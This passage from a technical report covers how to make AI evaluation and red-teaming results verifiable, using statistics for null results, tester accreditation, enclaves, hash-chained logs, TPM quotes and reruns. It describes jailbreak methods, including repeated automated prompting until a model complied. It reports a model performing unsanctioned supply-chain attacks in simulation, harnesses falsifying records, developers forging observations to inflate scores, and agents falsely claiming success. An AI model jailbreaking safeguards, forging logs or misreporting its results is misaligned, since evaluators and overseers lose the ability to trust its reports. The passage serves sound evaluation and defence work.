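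Human red-teaming does not meet the rule of three's conditions anyway, because testers learn from each failure and their probability of success changes as they go. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. Finding a *universal* jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than 7 hours on the other. If the expert had made one attempt every two minutes on the stronger system, there would have been 200 failures after 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the rule of three would have put the success rate below 1.5 percent. Less than an hour later, the expert might have had a universal jailbreak.

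Attempts by the same person are not independent either. Suppose ten testers make 30 attempts each, and success depends almost entirely on whether a tester knows a certain trick. The exercise then provides ten independent observations instead of 300. If none of the ten succeeds, the upper bound on the share of such testers who know the trick is 26 percent. This bound also assumes the ten are a random sample of the people who might attack the system, but recruiters do not choose testers that way.

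Adaptation can also make a null result stronger evidence than the rule suggests. Three hundred failures by an expert who keeps changing approach are better evidence than 300 failures with random prompts. The formula has no term for skill, so it can't be used to calculate how much better.

The word "serious" needs a definition before the test begins. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort a working attack takes, and how easily an attacker could discover the technique. A session statement could define a serious failure as CJS-3 or above. Assessors may use their judgement to assign a higher level than the calculated score indicates, so the statement should also name who decides.

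Different definitions can produce results that seem to contradict each other. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Six weeks later, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreak of the same model below an estimated cost of $14,000. These results can both be true, because a jailbreak that works on a few requests is not universal. The testers were also different people. The jailbreak behind the government's restriction no longer worked by the time of the second report, so the safeguards may also have changed.

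FAR.AI's wording is a better model for reporting a null result than "no serious failure", because it specifies how much an attacker could spend without success. An evaluator could also report the testers' certificates, hours, access and instructions, and which harms they tried to elicit. The type of harm can matter as much as the hours. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of AISI's red team says that eliciting help with biological misuse takes 5 hours, while eliciting other harmful content takes 10 minutes.

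### Certifying testers instead of tests

Other fields have long relied on tests that nobody can fully check afterwards, and they certify the testers. To accredit a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, an outside body examines its staff, methods, equipment and impartiality. Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare results. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation scheme for AI evaluators.

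A proficiency test for red teams could use a model with planted weaknesses. If a team finds eight out of ten, its detection rate for weaknesses of that kind is probably between 44 and 97 percent. The range is wide because the test has only ten weaknesses. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than natural ones. Still, the result is better evidence of skill than a list of qualifications.

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, rates the attacker as well as the product. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it required. The total is its *attack potential*, and a certificate states what level of attack the product withstood. A red-teaming report could also state, for example, that a model resisted experts who had two weeks, full documentation and no access to an unprotected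 version. Such a rating would be harder to keep current for a model, because a novice can copy a jailbreak once someone publishes it.

AVERI's AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, for audits of limited duration, to AAL-4, for continuous verification that should withstand deception by the company. Audit Cards, a reporting format from 2025, cover who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Signed sessions can support the entries on access and timing, but readers still have to take the auditor's word on conflicts of interest.

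### Keeping the prompts from the developer

As with fixed prompts, a developer that runs the interface can read every message and train on it. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer that knows the testers' methods could improve its score on the chosen measure without making the model safer, and that prompts about weapons or cyberattacks may contain information that should not spread. Some developers promise to keep no data, but testers cannot verify this.

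The enclave endpoint solves much of this, since testers can encrypt their messages for it, as the evaluators did in the double-blind pilots. The outside log should receive only hashes with a random string mixed in. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) explains that OpenMined's workflow lets the model's owner approve or reject each question. This part of the earlier designs does not carry over to human testers, because a developer cannot approve messages that have not been written yet. It can approve in advance only the endpoint's program and general rules for the session.

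According to Bucknall and colleagues, developers may also demand assurance during the test that testers are staying within agreed bounds. A program in the enclave could check each message against those bounds and report to the developer only that it had stopped a session. This would reveal little, but a mistaken stop could end a legitimate test, so the parties need a way to appeal.

Sealed sessions also leave out any safeguard that requires the developer's staff to read conversations. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among the safeguards for Fable 5, but staff cannot investigate suspicious messages they cannot decrypt. A sealed test may therefore make such a system look weaker than it is, because the developer might notice and ban a real attacker.

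Secrecy can also make testers less effective. Anthropic wrote after one outside audit that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Its later work with CAISI and AISI involved daily contact during critical phases. The developer also has to learn about a failure eventually to fix it. A tester can publish a commitment to each finding on the day of discovery and show the developer the details once the evaluator has published the result. If a flaw is dangerous and the model is already in use, waiting that long would be irresponsible, so the session statement should allow immediate disclosure.

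### Automated attackers in enclaves

An evaluator can replace the human tester with a model that writes attacks, reads the replies and tries again. As with a simulated user, the evaluator can hash this attacker model and an auditor can replay it. If the attacker and the target run together in an enclave with no network connection, the attacker cannot get outside help or keep attempts out of the log.

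The evaluator can also use the rule of three here. If the evaluator starts 300 separate runs with fresh random seeds and no shared memory, the runs are independent, even though the attacker adapts within each one. If the attacker never succeeds, the evaluator can state that it succeeds in at most about 1 percent of runs, but this bound doesn't apply to a better attacker.

AISI already uses language models in place of most parts of an evaluation. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test with Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the whole scenario. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in these simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. An attestation would need to record that AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity. An enclave could in principle cover all of a test like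 this, because the test involves no outside services or people.

People still shape the result through the instructions they give the attacker. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five sets of instructions from real human exercises into 45 versions and gave them to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five targets. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined harm. A developer who chooses the wording could therefore reduce the number of failures without changing the target, so the evaluator should write the instructions and commit to them beforehand.

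A developer with a copy of a fixed attacker can also train its model until the attacker fails, but the model may remain just as vulnerable to people. The evaluator can keep the attacker's weights and prompt secret while publishing their hashes, but will still have to replace the attacker regularly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security evaluations must keep changing because real adversaries adapt to particular targets and defences. Gray Swan has repeated its prompt injection competition for similar reasons, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

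Automated attackers may come to match experts. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range AISI has built. But breaking into computers is a different skill from getting past a model's safeguards, and AISI's own red team combines people with automation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the team sent thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a request, until it complied. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT.

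An evaluator can divide the work in a similar way, with people searching for new attacks and an enclave measuring how often each one works. Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack often fails when repeated on the same model, so this measurement is needed. If an attack works in 60 of 200 independent repetitions, its success rate is probably between 24 and 36 percent. Measuring the rate is simplest for attacks that consist of a single message. In a longer conversation, the model may answer differently when the attack is repeated, and the tester's next message may no longer make sense.

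## Assembling the evidence for a whole run and checking it by rerunning

A long agent run produces several kinds of evidence, such as enclave reports, notarised web pages and testers' signatures. An auditor has to establish that these pieces belong to the same run and are in the right order, and that this run led to the published score. A chain of hashes can do this, but it can't show that each entry was true when the harness wrote it, so an auditor may also want a second record, spot checks or a rerun.

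Suppose an agent has to find the year in which each of a town's twelve public buildings got its present roof, and scores a point only if all twelve years are right. Of the 40 observations in the run, 22 come from programs in a measured container, 9 from notarised web pages, 4 from searches through an enclave proxy, 3 from a commercial database of building permits that does not sign its replies, and 2 from a tester who plays the town clerk.

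### Chaining the steps

Before the run, the harness hashes the identities of the model, harness, grader and task together with the evaluator's nonce. The result is h₀. After each step it computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, stepᵢ),

where a step is one model output or one observation. The example has 81 steps: 40 actions, 40 observations and the final answer. At the end, the enclave signs h₈₁ together with the model's hash and the score, and an outside service adds the time.

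If someone later changes a year in step 17, h₁₇ and every hash after it change, so the last hash no longer matches the signed value. Deleting a step or swapping two steps has the same effect.

Each entry also records the type of evidence supporting the observation and the hash of that evidence, such as the notary's signed transcript. The auditor should check the type against the evidence, because a developer could label an invented page "notarised". *Epistemic Guard* (2026) builds a related rule into software for agents. The software distinguishes seven kinds of provenance and has no function for signing text the model wrote or content from untrusted tools.

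An auditor can receive the hashes without the content. Short entries are easy to guess, so *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, a draft Toraman submitted to the IETF, allows them to be hashed with a secret key.

The final hash has to leave the developer's control promptly. A developer who holds both the chain and the signing key can change step 17, recompute the 65 hashes from there on and sign the new final hash. The developer can also keep two valid chains for one run and show them to different auditors. Toraman notes that only an outside witness can detect this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept on another of the developer's own servers may reveal tampering but still leaves the developer among the parties everyone must trust.

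### False and missing entries

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain reveals when a harness falsifies its own record. They added one to the coding assistant aider. In 14 runs they made aider leave the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

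Records can be wrong without any intent to deceive. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem or one other left tool calls missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Running SWE-agent in an enclave would not help, because its published code causes the gap and the enclave would sign the incomplete record.

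Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no test of the log alone can show whether the log is complete. The agent may have done only what the log lists, or it may also have taken a forbidden action that the log omits. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. Signing the entries doesn't help, because an omitted action has no entry to sign. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log with entries anchored on a blockchain, accordingly lists completeness as a non-goal.

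Someone else therefore has to keep a second record. Dai and colleagues logged, from outside the harness, its traffic with the model, every process it started and every file it changed. They compared this log with the harness's own record to find what the harness had left out or added. Using rules fixed before the runs, they caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, language models read altered records without the second log, and the best of them detected only half of the alterations.

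Logging the model's traffic would not have shown that the page about the library roof was invented, because the harness did pass that page to the model. Dai and colleagues built a similar case, in which a program changed a failing test result to a passing one before the result reached either the model or the record. The traffic log contained the false pass, but the process log also held the test's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change. For web pages, a notary serves the same purpose as the process log.

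Whoever keeps the second log could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues compared their log with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched exactly. Such a match is good evidence when an outsider evaluates the model. But a developer evaluating its own model is also the provider, so in that case the evaluator has to keep the second log.

### Formats for the record

Existing standards can express most of this evidence. RATS, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, separates the roles of the machine that produces evidence, the verifier that compares it with expected values, and the party that relies on the verdict. In an evaluation, these would be the enclave, the auditor and the reader of the score. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a token format from the RATS work that can nest one set of claims inside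 another. The final statement could use this format to include the reports from the container and the proxy.

SCITT standardises how signed statements are published. An issuer submits one to a transparency service, which checks it against a policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline. The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*). The interface for these services was still awaiting publication that month, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. An evaluator could register the final statement so that every reader gets the same version, but the log would not show unfavourable runs that a developer never registered. Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency does not stop issuers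 from being dishonest, but does make them accountable.

The third format, in-toto, comes from software distribution. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and describes how someone produced it. This suits the container image, the harness and the grader, which all exist before the run. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) contrasts in-toto with what a live agent run needs, since a run has effects while it is under way and may turn out differently each time. An evaluator would therefore use in-toto for the software, RATS for the machine and SCITT for the published result.

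Some tools already combine such pieces. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* describes software that wraps an evaluation's output files in signed envelopes and can obtain SCITT receipts for them. *TessPay* (2026), a payment system for agents, puts notarised transcripts of the task's delegation, the model's reasoning and the tool calls into one document and publishes a single hash covering them all. But *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the commercial evaluation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI and found that none cryptographically signs its results.

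### Binding an outcome to a hardware quote

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* reports a small experiment on the last link, between the outcome and the machine. It used a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores measurements of a computer's software and signs them on request. The signed report, called a quote, has a field for the requester's own data. In the experiment, this field held the hash of the outcome and a fresh nonce, so the signature covered both. The experiment then tested four cases.

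| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected software, fresh nonce | Attested |
| Different model measurement | Contested |
| Old quote presented under a new nonce | Expired |
| Different outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The experiment used no agent, and the record of the agent's action, called an action evidence package, was synthetic. The TPM was a software emulator, the model's measurement was an arbitrary value used in place of the hash of a real model file, and the verifier was a minimal program written for the test. The experiment shows that the parts work together, but gives no evidence about the security of real hardware.

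Sokolov published a follow-up in August 2026 that kept the emulated TPM but replaced the minimal verifier with Veraison, an established open-source one. Veraison rejected a changed outcome and a damaged signature, but it accepted an old quote in a new session because its rules for this kind of quote never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had sent. The omission was hard to notice because Veraison's reply repeated the new nonce. A one-line change and an extra policy rule fixed the problem. According to Sokolov's audit of the source code, Veraison's other TPM scheme has the same gap, while its schemes for AMD and Arm enclaves do check the nonce. An evaluator should test any verifier with a replayed quote before relying on it.

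The follow-up also moved the outcome's hash from the requester's field into one of the TPM's registers, which Veraison compared with a stored reference value. Someone therefore had to know the outcome and store the matching value before the check. For an evaluation, keeping the hash in the requester's field is simpler, with h₈₁ and the score in place of the synthetic outcome, because the auditor would otherwise have to compute a new reference value from each submitted record.

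### Runtime proof of execution

Rhodes and Kang give a formal definition of a valid record. An execution is a triple x = (C, T, R). The contract C states what the agent may do, T is the signed record of events, and R contains what a replay needs, such as software versions, random seeds and captured inputs. The record is valid if it is well formed and passes five checks:

1. A current contract authorised the run.
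2. A gateway approved every action that had an effect, and the action stayed within the approved scope.
3. No effect followed from an action that the gateway refused.
4. Each event contains the hash of the one before it, and the signatures verify.
5. The versions and inputs in R match the hashes in the events.

In an evaluation, the contract would be the committed settings file, including its permitted tools and network rules. An agent that opened a forbidden page would fail the second check if the harness recorded the request.

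That condition also appears in the security theorem. The probability that an adversary gets a valid record for a run that broke the rules is at most

(negligible cryptographic terms) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

Here ε_tc is the probability that an effect goes unrecorded, ε_dep that the run used an undeclared input, and ε_clock that the recorder's clock fails. All three depend on how well people build and run the system. If effects go unrecorded in 1 percent of runs, stronger cryptography cannot bring the bound below 1 percent. Rhodes and Kang reduce ε_tc by giving only one component the credentials to make changes, and by making it wait for the recorder's acknowledgement before each one. An evaluator could control network access in the same way.

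Their prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. That is 66 percent of the 4.1 milliseconds a minimal task takes, but negligible compared with a language model call that lasts seconds. A record of eight events takes about 1.1 kilobytes when compressed, without the captured inputs. The validator rejected every record from the attacks that Rhodes and Kang simulated, which either bypassed the gateway or altered the record. The second and fourth checks are meant to catch such attacks. The result confirms that those two checks work as written, but it is little evidence about more sophisticated attacks.

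An invented web page could still pass all five checks, because this scheme treats it as a captured input. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a successful replay shows only consistency with the recorded inputs, not that outside sources would give the same answers again.

### Evidence for the 40 observations

In the roof example, the evaluator acts as the notary for the web pages. The developer has the account with the permit database, so the developer's server fetches the database's replies and passes them to the harness.

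| Observations | Mechanism | Parties trusted | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 from the container | Enclave report on the image and programs | Chip maker, and whoever guards the machine against physical attack | That the programs do what their descriptions promise |
| 9 web pages | Notarised TLS transcripts | Evaluator, website operators | That the pages are accurate, and that nobody edited them for the run |
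| 4 searches | Signature of the enclave proxy | Chip maker, the proxy's host, search engine | That other users would get the same results |
| 3 permit replies | Entry in the hash chain only | Developer, permit database | That the database sent them |
| 2 messages from the clerk | Tester's signature | Tester, accreditation body | That the tester wrote them without help |

A score can depend on the developer's word even when 37 of the task's 40 observations, or 92.5 percent, carry outside evidence of their origin. Suppose the library's year, 1987, appears only in a permit reply, which is one of the three observations without such evidence. An employee could have looked up the year and written that reply on the developer's server. The 37 observations would be genuine, but the point would still show nothing about the agent. If 500 tasks all had this structure, the developer could truthfully report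 outside evidence for 92.5 percent of the observations, even though every score would depend on its word.

A more informative figure is the share of passed tasks in which every decisive observation has outside evidence. To find these observations, an evaluator could adapt a method from Sediqin and colleagues, who trace each value in a correct answer to its source in the run. The value may come from a program's output or a document the agent read, or the agent may have typed it with no visible source. This method would trace "1987" to the permit reply. It would miss an observation that influences what the agent does without containing the answer, such as a forged page that names the right database to search.

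A stricter rule treats everything the model read before answering as decisive. Under this rule, the three permit replies leave the whole run unattested. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proves a comparable result for chains of agents, where one unverifiable agent in the middle prevents verification of all those after it.

It is better to authenticate the three replies. The enclave proxy could fetch them if the developer gives it the access key, or the database could sign them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt of what it observed, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Signing removes the need to trust the developer for those replies, but only if the service cooperates.

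### Comparing a claimed score with a rerun

In a rerun, an outside party repeats the evaluation in a fresh environment, querying the websites and services again. A replay of the model's outputs uses the recorded observations instead.

Suppose the developer claims 62 percent on 500 tasks, and the outside party gets 55 percent on 500. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

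√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 500) = 0.0311,

or 3.11 percentage points. The gap of 7 points is therefore about 2.25 standard errors. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance in about 2.4 percent of comparisons between equally good runs, so an auditor who checked 40 honest developers should expect to find one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true gap runs from 0.9 to 13.1 points.

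A rerun of this size can also miss real inflation. If the claimed score is truly 7 points too high, a comparison with 500 tasks on each side will find a significant difference (at the usual 5 percent level) only about 61 percent of the time. Raising this to 80 percent takes about 770 tasks on each side. If the outside party can rerun only 100 tasks, the same gap is 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence of inflation.

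When both sides ran the same tasks, comparing results task by task is usually more sensitive than comparing totals. The developer passed 310 tasks and the outside party 275, a difference of 35. If 60 tasks passed only for the developer and 25 only for the outside party, the two disagree on 85 tasks, and the difference is 35/√85, or 3.8 standard errors. If they disagree on 245 tasks, it is 35/√245, or 2.2 standard errors. Developers should therefore publish the result of each task as well as the total.

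These formulas assume that chance affects each task separately. A website outage or an afternoon slowdown affects many tasks at once, and scores then vary more than the formulas predict. On the program optimisation benchmark *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the model Hy4-Preview scored 34.6, 32.7 and 40.2 percent in three rounds, a spread of 7.4 points. The scores of another model, Hy3, varied by about one point.

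An agent's overall score can also stay steady across repeated runs while its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of one coding agent in which the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some repeats and failed in others. One task that passes for the developer and fails for the auditor is therefore weak evidence of forgery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises recording repeated independent runs before declaring a difference between two systems. The developer and auditor should also agree beforehand on how large a gap between their results would count against the claim.

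Before repeating a whole run, an auditor can rerun just the grader on the saved output. Sediqin and colleagues did this for the benchmark Agents' Last Exam and found that the benchmark's own grader now gave zero to some recorded passes. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four of their conditions: the grader reproduced the pass, the answer came from traceable work, the agent had not falsely claimed success, and the result was stable over five runs.

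### How many observations to check

Spot checks of individual observations take less work than a rerun. If the developer forged 5 percent of a large set, *n* random checks will find at least one forgery with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 95 percent for 59 checks. Zhou derives the corresponding bound for replay checks of a model's behaviour. After *n* clean checks, the rate of deviation is at most 1 − α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. For *n* = 59 and α = 0.05, this bound is just under 5 percent.

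The calculation assumes that a check always detects a forgery. If it does so only half the time, for instance because the service no longer has the old data, the auditor needs 119 checks.

A single decisive forgery among 40 observations is much harder to find by random sampling. Checking *k* of the 40 finds it with probability *k*/40, so ten checks have a 25 percent chance and the auditor needs 38 for a 95 percent chance. Random sampling is a poor choice here anyway, because software can verify the signatures on all 37 signed observations and the auditor can then rerun all three permit requests against the database.

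A developer could raise its score on a 500-task benchmark from 55 to 62 percent by forging one observation in each of 35 tasks. If each task has 40 observations, an auditor would need to check about 1,640 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding a forgery. But the auditor can skip the failed tasks, because a developer who wants a higher score has no reason to forge failures. If tracing identifies the decisive observation in each of the 310 passed tasks, checking that observation in 25 of them, chosen at random, gives the same 95 percent chance. These checks would still miss any forgery that the tracing overlooks.

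### Changed websites and forged records

Three months after the run, the auditor opens a web page from the record and finds no mention of 1987. The developer may have invented the page, or the site's owner may have edited it since. The auditor can't tell which by comparing the two texts. Suppose 10 percent of pages have changed innocently and the developer forged another 5 percent. In 59 checks, the auditor would find about 6 innocent differences and 3 forgeries, so two out of three mismatches would be harmless.

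The notary's transcript settles the question for a notarised page. The site's edit history or an independent archive may help with other pages. An auditor checking an unsigned permit reply may have only the database's own logs. Zhao recommends allowing three verdicts on a claim (supported, contradicted and undecidable) and fixing the rule for choosing between them in advance. When a decisive record no longer exists, the auditor should report the claim as undecidable and name the missing record.

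Scores have the same problem, since a fall from 62 to 55 percent over three months could come from changes to the websites. Paired reruns can separate some of the explanations. The developer and the outside party run the same model on the same tasks, starting each task within minutes of each other and tossing a coin to decide who goes first. Changes and outages then affect both runs about equally.

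If the developer still gets 62 percent and the outside party 55, three months of changes to the web cannot explain the gap. The cause must be a difference between the two set-ups, such as the processor, the user accounts, the location or tampering. The two parties can look for it by swapping one component at a time. If both now get 55 percent, the developer's set-up has no advantage today, but the old record could still be false.

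A second model can help check the old score. Suppose an outside party tested an open model on the same tasks at the time of the original run, and it scored 50 percent then and 44 percent now. If changes in the environment affected both models alike, they may explain about 6 of the 7 points. The remaining difference of about 1 point is calculated from four scores, so its standard error is about 4.4 points if the scores are independent. With that much uncertainty, the check could easily miss a moderate forgery.

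Pairing the runs from the start is more reliable, with the outside party running the model alongside the developer's original evaluation. Each agent needs its own accounts and its own copy of anything it can change, or one could take the last seat on a flight that the other was about to book. The clerk's part is harder to duplicate because a tester who has just answered one agent will remember the conversation when the other asks. The evaluator can randomly assign a different tester to each side, but then needs many tasks to average out the differences between testers.
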